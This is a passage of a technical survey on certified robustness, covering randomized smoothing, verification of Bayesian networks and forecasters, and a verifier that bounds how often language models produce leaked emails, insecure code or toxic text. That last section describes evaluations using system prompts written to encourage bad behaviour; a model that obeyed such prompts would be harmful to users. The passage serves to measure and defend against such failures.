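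More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy ones. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, g classified 67% of the images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at radius 0.5. The largest radius that could be certified was 0.95. With σ = 1, g classified 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified at radius 3. A perturbation of size 1 can change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each out of 255.

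Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the usual interval is slightly too cautious, because n copies allow only n + 1 possible counts and so only n + 1 possible bounds. Adding a random number to the calculation makes the error probability exactly α. However, the gain is small when all copies agree, which is the case that gives the largest radius. With 100,000 copies, the radius then exceeds 3.84σ in half of the runs.

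Larger savings come from choosing the number of copies during the run. Ten copies may be enough to show that an image can't be certified at the required radius, while another image may still be undecided after 100,000. The standard procedure can't draw more copies for the second image, because it has already used its permitted error probability, α. Voráček uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every copy and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p_A. One version updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... copies and allows the k-th update an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues.

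### Two descriptions of one method

Li et al. and Anderson et al. disagree on whether to call smoothing's guarantees probabilistic or deterministic, and later papers are divided in the same way. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) calls the final certificates probabilistic because they hold with confidence 1 − α. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) calls g deterministic, because averaging over all possible noise leaves nothing random, and applies the "high probability" qualifier to the estimate of that average.

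The alarm classifier shows that both descriptions can be right. Its p_A was derived from geometry, so the radius of just under 0.5 is proved, with no failure probability α. If the operator instead estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, the claim would still cover every perturbation within the stated radius, but it would hold with 99.9% confidence instead of being proved.

A third wording is harder to defend. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that with smoothing, a neural network is "robust with a high probability", instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The probability describes the evidence for the claim, but this wording makes it part of the claim, as if a few perturbations in the ball might succeed. It also attributes the robustness to the original network, when the guarantee is about the smoothed classifier g.

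### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

Suppose the alarm classifier f wrongly returns "alarm" throughout a square of side 0.001 centred on (0.3, 0). Noisy copies of (0.25, 0) land in that square about 2.5 times in a million, so the certified radius hardly changes. At (0.3, 0), 0.05 away, the smoothed classifier g still returns "normal", but f raises a false alarm. The certificate is true of g, so it doesn't protect an operator who keeps using f.

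Each prediction from g requires running f many times. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction. The program abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Each prediction estimates g's answer and has its own small chance of error. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can't change g's answer but can bring the two leading classes close to a tie, which makes the program abstain often. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

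The confidence level doesn't cover rounding errors either. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates because of rounding.

### Smoothing without sampling

If the noise can take only a few values, a program can try them all and compute the class shares exactly. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this for digital images, whose colour values lie on a scale from 0 to 255. Instead of adding noise, the method splits the scale at some point for each colour value and replaces the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. The proof doesn't require the split points to be independent, so one number can determine all of them.

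In the simplest setting there are 255 possible splits, so the program classifies 255 simplified images and counts the votes. Changing one colour value by one level affects only the split between the old and new levels, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading class has 200 votes and the runner-up has 40, an attacker must change at least 80 votes to produce a tie. The answer therefore stays the same under any changes that total fewer than 80 levels across the image. This bound is in the ℓ₁ norm and has no failure probability α, because the program counts the votes from every split.

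Levine and Feizi report larger certified ℓ₁ radii than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their proof doesn't apply to Gaussian noise and the ℓ₂ norm. They cite a deterministic ℓ₂ method whose computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it can smooth only a low-dimensional layer inside the network.

Voting also works for neural networks that classify graphs (social networks, for example). *AGNNCert* (2025) divides a graph into parts and gives deterministic guarantees against changes to nodes, edges and node features. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes a version of this approach in which a fixed hash function assigns each edge to one group, so adding or deleting an edge can change only one group's vote.

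Several methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling for each new image but give up part of the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict p_A in a single run. It compares the network's predictions with sampled estimates on a calibration set and subtracts a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the computation saved on sampling matched the computation used for training after about 100,000 images.

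The probability now covers the random draw of the calibration images and the next image, instead of the noise around one image. It applies only if the next image comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, which rules out an image that an attacker has already altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with this by requiring only the clean images behind the altered ones to come from that distribution. Its guarantee limits how often, on average over future images, a test that needs little compute approves a prediction that a perturbation has changed.

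With that limit set at 5%, the faster test certified 56.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, using 51 runs of the network per image. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% with 2,000 runs. However, the faster test guarantees only that few approved predictions are wrong on average, not that no perturbation of a particular image succeeds.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as roughly linear near the image and derives an approximate distribution for its output under noise. The method then samples from that distribution, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. Its confidence interval accounts for the error in this sampling but not for the difference between the approximate distribution and the true one. For instance, a linear approximation made at (0.25, 0) would miss the tiny faulty square in the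 alarm classifier, and it could also miss a larger fault that lowers the true p_A.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the current class is correct, so an altered input can also receive a certificate. If the true readings are (1, 0), the correct answer is "alarm", but an attacker who changes them to (0.25, 0) gets "normal" with a valid radius of almost 0.5.

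The reply is that this attacker moved the readings by 0.75, further than the certified radius. If the operator knows that no attacker can move them by more than 0.4, a certified radius of almost 0.5 around the received readings also covers the true ones, so g gives the same answer at both. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but point out that the shared answer may still be wrong. The certificate therefore rules out a successful attack only if someone can justify the limit on the attacker, and it never shows that the answer is correct.

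They also object that the limit on perturbations may use the wrong norm. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by one level out of 255 is a perturbation of size 1.5 in the ℓ₂ norm, so a certificate of radius 0.5 doesn't cover it, although hardly anyone could see the difference. Small rotations can also fall outside the certified radius. Researchers have responded by using other kinds of noise, including some for the ℓ₁ norm and for attacks that alter a limited number of pixels. This helps when the defender knows which changes to expect, but an attacker can choose a kind that the certificate doesn't cover.

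Certificates may also help attackers by showing them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. Withholding them offers little protection if the attacker has a copy of the model, since anyone who can run f on noisy inputs can estimate the radius. Knowing the radius can save effort only if the attacker can make changes larger than the radius.

Cullen and colleagues agree that even partial protection improves security, but they think the word "guarantee" is likely to make users neglect other defences, and they call the result "security theater". They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees rather than data on how people who deploy certified models behave. Their objection is strongest when a supplier advertises a model as "certified" without stating the norm, radius and noise level, because a buyer then can't tell which attacks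 the certificate excludes.

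## Proving statements about a model's output distribution

Randomized smoothing adds randomness to a classifier to make its answer more stable. A probabilistic forecaster already outputs a distribution. The grid operator's original specification, that demand exceeds 4 with probability at most 5%, is a statement about that distribution. Branch and bound proved it for every pair of readings in the square.

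The proof needs no random samples because the network outputs the parameters of its distribution. This still works if the network also outputs the standard deviation σ. The 5% limit is then the same as

μ + 1.645σ ≤ 4

where the left side is the forecast's quantile at level 0.95. The expression is linear in the two outputs, so an ordinary verifier can treat it as one more layer. (Forecasters that only produce samples offer no such formula.)

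Bounding μ and σ separately would ignore the relationship between them. Suppose σ were 1.5 − μ/4, so that it fell from 1.5 to 1 as μ rose from 0 to 2. The separate worst cases, μ = 2 and σ = 1.5, give 4.47, which is over the limit. But they never occur together, and the combined expression never exceeds 3.65.

The original forecaster's exceedance probability is 2.3% for the worst readings and about 0.25% when averaged over uniformly drawn readings. The average would meet a 1% limit, even though the probability exceeds that limit for 8.8% of pairs of readings. An operator who must meet the limit every day needs the worst case, while one who cares only about the total risk over a year could use the average, provided the readings are uniform.

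### Between the average and the worst case

Often an operator knows something about how the readings are distributed, but not everything. Berrada and colleagues cover such cases with one general form:

for all p in 𝒫: ψ(f(p)) ≤ 0

Here 𝒫 is a set of input distributions, f(p) is the distribution of the output when the input is drawn from p, and ψ turns an output distribution into a number. For the operator, ψ is the probability that demand exceeds 4, minus 0.05.

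If every distribution in 𝒫 puts all its probability on a single input, the guarantee reduces to a deterministic one. For ordinary robustness, 𝒫 has one such distribution for each input in the ball, and ψ is the expected score of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. In a network without randomness, the expected scores are the scores themselves, so the formula requires the correct class to score higher than the wrong class at every input in the ball.

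Extending 𝒫 from single points to all distributions on the square makes no difference to the operator, because an average can't exceed the largest value. The extension would matter for a limit on the variance of demand. Each fixed pair of readings gives a variance of 1, but if the readings vary so that μ is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, the variance is 2.

Partial knowledge gives a result between the two extremes. Suppose we know from records that a averages zero, and we know nothing else about the readings.

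| What the operator knows about the readings | Highest possible average probability of exceeding capacity |
|---|---|
| They are uniform on the square | 0.25% |
| They lie in the square, and a averages zero | 1.14% |
| They lie in the square | 2.3% |

The proof of the middle figure subtracts 1.136 percentage points times a from the exceedance probability at each pair (a, b). This lowers the maximum without changing the average, since a averages zero. The corrected value is about 1.14% at both a = 1 (2.275 − 1.136) and a = −1 (0.003 + 1.136), and no higher anywhere else, so the average exceedance probability can't exceed 1.14%. The bound is exact, because a could be 1 on half the days and −1 on the other half.

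### Functional multipliers

The number 1.136 in this proof is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty attached to a constraint. Berrada and colleagues use multipliers for the constraints that link the layers of a network. The distribution of values in one layer determines the distribution in the next, but tracking these distributions exactly is hard. Their method drops this link and instead applies a penalty λ(y) to each value y that a layer can take. Since λ can be any function of y, they call it a functional multiplier. The problem then splits into a separate maximization for each layer. In the middle layers, the worst distribution always puts all its probability on a single value, so the program can search over values instead of distributions.

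Berrada and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step example. A random input X₀ lies between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance 1. The next value, X₁, follows a Gaussian centred at X₀² with variance 1, cut off to the range from 0 to 1. The task is to bound the average of e^(−X₁). Considering only the range of X₁ gives a bound of 1, from the worst value X₁ = 0. With a multiplier, the bound is

average of e^(−X₁) ≤ max over x in [0, 1] of (e^(−x) − λ(x)) + average of λ(X₁)

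This holds for every function λ because the last term adds back, on average, what the first term subtracts. The paper reports a bound of about 0.37 when λ is the best straight line.

That figure is too low because it was calculated with a mean of 1 for X₁, when the correct mean is about 0.54. The input must be 1 or −1 to have variance 1, so the Gaussian is indeed centred at 1, but cutting it off at 1 removes its upper half and lowers the mean. With the correct mean, a linear λ gives a bound of 0.66. The exact answer is e^(−1/2), about 0.61, and λ(x) = e^(−x) attains it because the first term is then zero. The example still illustrates that any multiplier gives a valid bound, a simple one improves on the naive bound, and the ideal one gives the exact answer.

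The theorem behind the method guarantees that an ideal multiplier exists whenever ψ is an average. Finding it is as hard as exact verification, so in practice the program restricts λ to a simple family, such as linear functions, and improves it by gradient descent. For networks without randomness, linear multipliers reproduce an older verification method. The final bound must be computed rigorously because, as Berrada and colleagues point out, estimating the averages from samples would make the guarantee hold only with a certain probability.

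### Networks with random weights

In 2021 researchers used this method mainly for Bayesian neural networks. Berrada and colleagues tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits and average their predictions over the random weights. The table shows the share of the first 500 test images for which they proved that no perturbation within a given ℓ∞ radius changes the averaged answer.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Radius | Bound propagation | Functional multipliers |
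|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

Using multipliers raised the time from about 17 seconds to about nine minutes. The radius for two layers is also tiny, about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

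They also tested networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The task was to recognise unfamiliar images by the network's low confidence, even after a small perturbation. The score is the probability that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. For the largest dropout network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the guaranteed score rose from 0% to 29.5%, which is still too low to prove that the detector beats guessing. An attack lowered the actual score only to 67.4%, so the guarantee may be low mostly because the proven bound is loose. For a small Bayesian network trained on digits, with letters as the unfamiliar images, the guarantee rose from 55.4% to 65.0%.

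The method requires every random quantity to be bounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each Gaussian weight at three standard deviations from its mean. The smallest network in the table has about 100,000 weights, and about 270 of them would fall outside that range in a typical draw from the untruncated distribution. The certificates therefore apply to the model with truncated weights, not the original.

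Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, removed this restriction. They build boxes of weights, as in the 2020 work on probabilistic safety, and compute the exact probability of each box. To bound the averaged prediction from below, they find the lowest output over each box and the whole input set, and average these values using the boxes' probabilities. They assume that weights outside all the boxes give the worst possible output. They also compute upper bounds on the averaged prediction and on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe on every input.

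The coin-tossing forecaster, whose mean is 2·ReLU(a + b) on heads and 2·ReLU(a − b) on tails, shows where such bounds lose precision. At (1, 1), the exceedance probability is 50% for heads and almost zero for tails, so the average over the coin is 25%, which is the true maximum on the square. The box method returns 50% because it takes the worst case for each side of the coin separately, using (1, 1) for heads and (1, −1) for tails. Splitting the square at b = 0 and bounding each half separately reduces the bound to 26%.

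Large networks are harder to handle because the box must be wider. With 100,000 independent Gaussian weights, a single box that contains half of the probability must let every weight vary by about 4.5 standard deviations in each direction. Bound propagation over this box gives very loose bounds unless the standard deviations are small. Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds for chest X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels but none for 224 by 224. On digits, networks with standard training had only low guarantees even at a radius of 0.001, while those trained for robustness still had useful ones at 0.1.

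Upper bounds on the averaged prediction can prove that a network's confidence is limited. Wicker and colleagues gave the X-ray classifier pictures of digits and clothing and proved that, for some of them, its confidence stayed below 80% under every small perturbation. For a medical system, proving that confidence stays limited on the wrong kind of image may be as useful as proving robustness.

Other papers each address one of the two orders of "for all" and "with probability". *BNN-DP* (2023) bounds the averaged prediction by dynamic programming over the layers' outputs instead of dividing up the space of weights. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* bounds the probability that a random network is safe on all inputs. It enlarges boxes of weights step by step, guided by the network's gradient, and reports bounds up to 40% tighter than earlier ones. Both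 methods replace the approach of *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which sampled networks, so its result held only at a stated confidence level.

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, 2024) approximates the whole output distribution by a mixture of Gaussian processes and proves a limit on the error, measured in Wasserstein distance. For a single output, this distance can be the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions. A small distance doesn't ensure that rare events have similar probabilities under both. Moving 0.25% of the probability up by four units gives a distance of only 0.01, but for a forecast with μ = 1 it could raise the probability that demand exceeds 4 from 0.135% to 0.385%.

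### Adding up a language model's responses

Language models also output distributions, but over text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In principle, a program could list all possible responses and add up the probabilities of those that break a rule, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

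Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, first posted in December 2025, describe a verifier that lists only the most likely ones and keeps account of the rest. It repeats three steps:

1. Take the most probable response that the program hasn't yet settled, whether finished or unfinished.
2. If it is finished, check it against the rule and add its probability to the "satisfies" or the "violates" total.
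3. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace it with all its one-token continuations.

The probability of a violation is at least the "violates" total and at most one minus the "satisfies" total. This is again branch and bound, applied to unfinished responses instead of boxes.

Suppose a language model writes tomorrow's scaled demand as a number one or two tokens long, and the operator wants the probability of a number above 4 to be at most 5%. The first run gives the opening tokens "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12%, 6% and 2%. After the opening token, the model either stops or adds ".5".

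| Run | Unfinished response | Finished responses it leads to | Bounds on the probability of a number above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | none | 0–100% |
| 2 | "1" | 1 (30%), 1.5 (20%) | 0–50% |
| 3 | "2" | 2 (18%), 2.5 (12%) | 0–20% |
| 4 | "3" | 3 (6%), 3.5 (6%) | 0–8% |
| 5 | "4" | 4 (4%), 4.5 (2%) | 2–4% |

After five runs, the program has proved the 5% limit without checking what follows "5". If later tokens can't undo a violation, the program can also check unfinished responses. It would then count "5" as a violation immediately, and the answer would be exactly 4%.

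Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this type can settle every response above a chosen probability in fewer runs than BEAVER. A response is never more probable than its beginning, so every such verifier has to expand all the unfinished responses above that probability, and BEAVER expands only those. Another program can still be faster on a particular question. In the example, a program that checked "5" at once and expanded "4" next would refute a limit of 3% in two runs, while BEAVER reaches "4" only on its fifth run.

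*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for violations directly. The method compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses, finds a direction that separates the two, and uses it to choose which branches to explore. It then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful responses it found. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and a poor choice of direction makes this bound weaker but never false. The method can help when harm is so rare that sampling finds none. In one of the paper's examples, no sampled response was harmful, so the lower end of the confidence interval was zero. However, the method gives only a lower bound, so it can't show that harm is rare enough. In the demand example, it could find the 4% in two runs but could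 never prove the 5% limit.

### What BEAVER could settle

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with openly available weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. The tasks check for leaked email addresses, insecure program code and toxic text. Each prompt combines a request with a system prompt written to encourage bad behaviour. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a violating response is above 10% and safe otherwise. If the bounds fall on both sides of 10%, the prompt stays open. These are the results for toxic text, where a separate classifier decides what is toxic:

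| Model | Proved risky | Proved safe | Open | 95% interval for the share proved risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 13.8–22.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 25.8–36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 83.0–90.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 89.5–95.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 90.3–96.1% |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, and less than 25 minutes for all 300 prompts when running 32 at once. Model size was not an obstacle because BEAVER only needs the model's next-token probabilities and doesn't propagate bounds through its layers. The models' ranking also depended on the task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but it had 103 risky prompts for insecure code, close to Gemma's 117.

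On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling verifier did, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. But that verifier also had to give proofs. It added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew at random, so repeated responses were wasted. Estimating the rate of toxic responses from a random sample, with a confidence level, is a stronger competitor. If 70% of the responses to a prompt are toxic, at least five of ten random responses will be toxic about 95% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% of the time if the rate is 10% or less. Ten responses of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs, while BEAVER averaged between 447 and 595 on this task, although it often had its answer earlier. For prompts with such high rates of toxic responses, a proof is therefore not clearly more useful than a confident estimate.

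Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the method of Nazeri and colleagues on 50 toxic-text prompts, giving both methods the same budget for each prompt. For Gemma, BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky and the other method proved 20. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 8 and the other method proved 6. The comparison used a threshold of 10%, so it doesn't test the rare harms that Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find.

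Proving safety at a strict limit is much harder, because the many unlikely responses add up. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, checking every continuation with a probability above 1% took 82 runs per prompt and left an average gap of 27 percentage points between the bounds. Lowering that threshold to 0.1% took 561 runs and left a gap of 22 points, and lowering it to 0.01% took 4,068 runs and left 18 points. If these trends continued, bringing the average gap below five points would take over half a million runs per prompt. The tested responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and longer ones branch further.

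The proofs also depend on the rule, the length limit and how the model picks tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the model's unmodified probabilities, so a product that sharpens them before choosing a token needs a new proof. They also mention that the served probabilities varied slightly between runs, so the bounds are exact only for the probabilities the program received, as with the rounding errors in image classifiers.

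### Proofs for each prompt, confidence over prompts

Each of these proofs covers a single prompt. To say something about a whole distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random and applied an exact binomial interval to the number proved risky. For Gemma, 281 of 300 gives an interval from 90.3% to 96.1%. The resulting statement contains three probabilities:

Pr over the 300 prompts [ Pr over p ∼ D [ Pr over y ∼ f(p) [ y is toxic ] > 10% ] ≥ L ] ≥ 95%

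Here p is a prompt, y is a response to it, and L, which depends on the sample, is the lower end of the interval. The innermost probability has proved bounds for each tested prompt. The middle one is the share of risky prompts in the distribution D. The outer one is the confidence level, needed only because the 300 prompts are a sample.

Open prompts count as not risky here, so L is a valid lower bound on the true share, but the upper end of the interval isn't a valid upper bound. For Qwen3-4B, the interval ends at 22.8%, but 54 prompts are risky and another 104 are open, so more than half of the sample could be risky. Running each prompt more times would reduce the uncertainty about open prompts, and drawing more prompts would narrow the interval.

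The confidence level also applies to each interval separately. On the email task, the 95% intervals of all five models have lower ends above 42%. To make a joint claim, one can take the 99% intervals, whose lower ends are above 40%. Each lower end exceeds the true share with a probability of at most 0.5%, so by a union bound the share is above 40% for all five models with at least 97.5% confidence. These intervals don't limit what an attacker can achieve with a system prompt that D doesn't contain.

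The same combination applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a bad answer after each chain. On insecure code, two models wrote 49 and 164 chains whose draft code passed the security check. BEAVER still proved the answer risky after 22% and 49% of these chains, respectively. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the line that causes the problem, so the models hadn't switched from secure to insecure code. But someone who read only the chain would have missed the risk.

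## Robustness certificates for probabilistic forecasters

A robustness certificate for a probabilistic forecaster limits how far the whole predicted distribution can move when the input readings change. A proof that electricity demand exceeds capacity with probability at most 5% doesn't provide this limit, because the forecast can still change a lot below capacity. If a faulty meter changes one reading slightly, the median and other quantiles may jump, and anyone who uses them to decide how much reserve power to buy will buy the wrong amount.

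### Measuring how far a forecast moves

A classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, but almost any perturbation changes a distribution a little. Robustness therefore needs a distance between distributions and a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance W1. In their definition, a forecaster f is ε–η robust at x if perturbations smaller than η move the forecast for each future time step t by less than ε:

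‖δ‖ < η implies W1(f(x)ₜ, f(x + δ)ₜ) < ε for every t

For two distributions on the real line with cumulative distribution functions F and G, W1 has two equivalent forms:

W1 = ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du = ∫ |F(r) − G(r)| dr

The first distance, W1, is the average gap between quantiles. It suits forecasters because people usually read a forecast through its quantiles, and it is in the same units as the outcome. If the small forecaster's mean rises from 1.0 to 1.2, every quantile rises by 0.2, so W1 is 0.2.

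A bound on W1 also limits how far an attacker can shift an expected cost, such as the cost of reserve power. If this cost changes by at most L per unit of demand and W1 is below ε, the expected cost changes by less than Lε. A bound on W1 gives no such limit for an exceedance probability, because an outcome counts as 0 just below the threshold and 1 just above it.

The definition treats each time step separately, so it can miss changes in how time steps depend on each other. Suppose demand has a 5% chance of exceeding capacity on each of two days. The chance that it does so on both days is 0.25% if the days are independent, and 5% if demand always exceeds capacity on both days or neither. A perturbation could raise this chance from 0.25% to 5% without changing either day's distribution.

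### Smoothing a forecaster

Yoon and colleagues make a forecaster more robust by adding noise to its inputs, as randomized smoothing does for classifiers. For each sample path, their algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every past observation, runs the forecaster on the noisy series and draws one possible future. The paths are samples from the smoothed forecast, whose cumulative distribution function G is the original forecaster's cumulative distribution function averaged over the input noise.

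Their first theorem bounds the smoothed forecast's local sensitivity, which is the largest possible ratio of W1 to ‖δ‖ as the perturbation δ shrinks to zero:

sensitivity ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

Here φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The proof has three steps:

1. W1 is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, so it is enough to bound the change at each threshold r and add up the results.
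2. At a fixed r, G(r) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise. A small shift of the input can change such an average by at most (‖δ‖/σ) φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))). The worst case is again a flat boundary, as in the proof for classifiers.
3. Integrating this limit over all thresholds gives the theorem.

If the smoothed forecast is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, then G(r) = Φ((r − m)/s). The integrand becomes φ((r − m)/s), which integrates to s, so the sensitivity is at most s/σ.

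Near (0.5, 0), the small forecaster's mean is 2a, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives the mean a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecast's own standard deviation is 1, so s = √(1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.02, and the bound at that point is 10.2. The true sensitivity is 2, because a small increase in a raises every quantile by twice as much.

The bound is five times too high because it depends only on the total spread. It must hold even if input noise caused all of that spread, but here nearly all of it is the forecast's own uncertainty. Even a forecaster that predicts the same Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for every input gets a bound of 10. A forecaster that predicts a wider distribution therefore gets a weaker certificate, although its forecasts may be no more sensitive to changes in the input.

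The operator can avoid this penalty because the forecast's own uncertainty is the same for all readings. Applying the theorem to the mean alone gives 0.2/0.1 = 2, and adding the same independent uncertainty to two distributions can't increase the W1 between them. This forecaster doesn't need smoothing, however. The W1 between two Gaussians with equal standard deviations is the distance between their means, and μ never changes by more than 2 per unit of ℓ₂ distance. W1 is therefore at most 2‖δ‖ for every pair of readings and every perturbation, which is a deterministic certificate for the original model. Smoothing is useful for forecasters that are too large for such a proof or that only produce samples.

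### From tiny perturbations to large ones

The theorem concerns perturbations that shrink to zero. Yoon and colleagues also prove that W1 is at most Cη for perturbations of any size η, with the same constant C for all inputs. This requires a single function of r, with a finite integral, that bounds the forecast's tail probability (the probability that the outcome is at least r in absolute value) for every input. It is enough for the mean and variance to stay within fixed limits, so Gaussian, negative binomial and most Student's t forecasts qualify if their parameters are bounded.

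The small forecaster doesn't qualify, since μ grows without limit as a grows and Gaussian noise can produce any reading. Capping μ at 2 would fix this, but the resulting constant C is poor. A proof that uses only the cap and the variance of 1 gives a C of about 56 for σ = 0.1. With 120 past observations instead of two readings, C would be about 490, because it is proportional to the average length of the noise vector.

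The bound that limits a smoothed classifier's class probabilities is more useful to the operator. It also applies to q(x), the smoothed forecast's probability of exceeding some threshold. For a perturbation of any size,

Φ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ

This certificate needs no assumption about tails. At (0.5, 0), the smoothed probability of exceeding capacity is 0.16%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.0016) is −2.94 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, the smoothed probability stays at or below 5% for every perturbation of size up to 0.1 × (2.94 − 1.645), or 0.13. The true distance to the 5% limit is about 0.66, so the certificate is valid but conservative.

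Applying the same inequality to every threshold bounds each quantile. For example, after a perturbation of size σ, the new median must lie between the old 16% and 84% quantiles.

### What remains for sampling

All of these calculations use the exact G, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. Yoon and colleagues draw 100 sample paths in their experiments but give no procedure for turning them into a bound with a confidence level. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees only that an estimate of G from 100 paths is within 16 percentage points of the true G at 99% confidence. Samples also cannot show how the distribution behaves beyond the largest sampled outcome, however many paths are drawn, so a reliable upper bound on the theorem's integral needs a separate assumption about the tails.

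An exceedance probability is easier to certify because a binomial interval is enough. If none of 100 paths exceeds capacity, the probability is at most 4.5% with 99% confidence, and the certified radius in the example is only 0.005. With 10,000 paths, about 16 would exceed capacity, and the certified radius would be about 0.11, close to the exact 0.13. The operator could then claim, with 99% confidence, that no perturbation within the certified radius pushes the smoothed probability above 5%. Cohen and colleagues give this kind of guarantee for classifiers, with a class in place of the exceedance probability.

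### DeepAR under attack

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR using four public datasets: exchange rates, daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, road traffic and electricity use. The attack searches for a change to past observations that shifts the forecast for a chosen day or hour. The attack size η is the ℓ₂ norm of the relative changes, so raising a single observation by 50% gives η = 0.5. The smoothing noise is also relative, with σ = 0.1 for electricity and 0.5 for the other datasets. Some models were also trained on data with added noise of standard deviation 0.1.

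The table gives the error for the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs. This error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values.

| Dataset | Attack size η | Original | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Exchange rates | 1.0 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| M4 daily | 0 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
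| M4 daily | 1.0 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Traffic | 0 | 18.3% | 22.9% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 43.5% | 38.9% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Electricity | 0 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 40.3% | 40.1% | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack by about a tenth on three datasets and hardly at all on the electricity dataset. Training with noise helped more on every dataset, but it comes with no certificate. Neither the main results nor the appendix gives a certified value, such as the theorem's integral for a trained model or a guaranteed limit on W1. The reported figures measure the error of point forecasts under one attack, and a stronger attack might increase it.

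Certificates would have guaranteed very little at these attack sizes. An attack of size 1.0 is twice the smoothing noise on three of the datasets, so the quantile bound would only place the median after the attack between the 2.3% and 97.7% quantiles from before the attack. On the electricity dataset, the attack is ten times the noise, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

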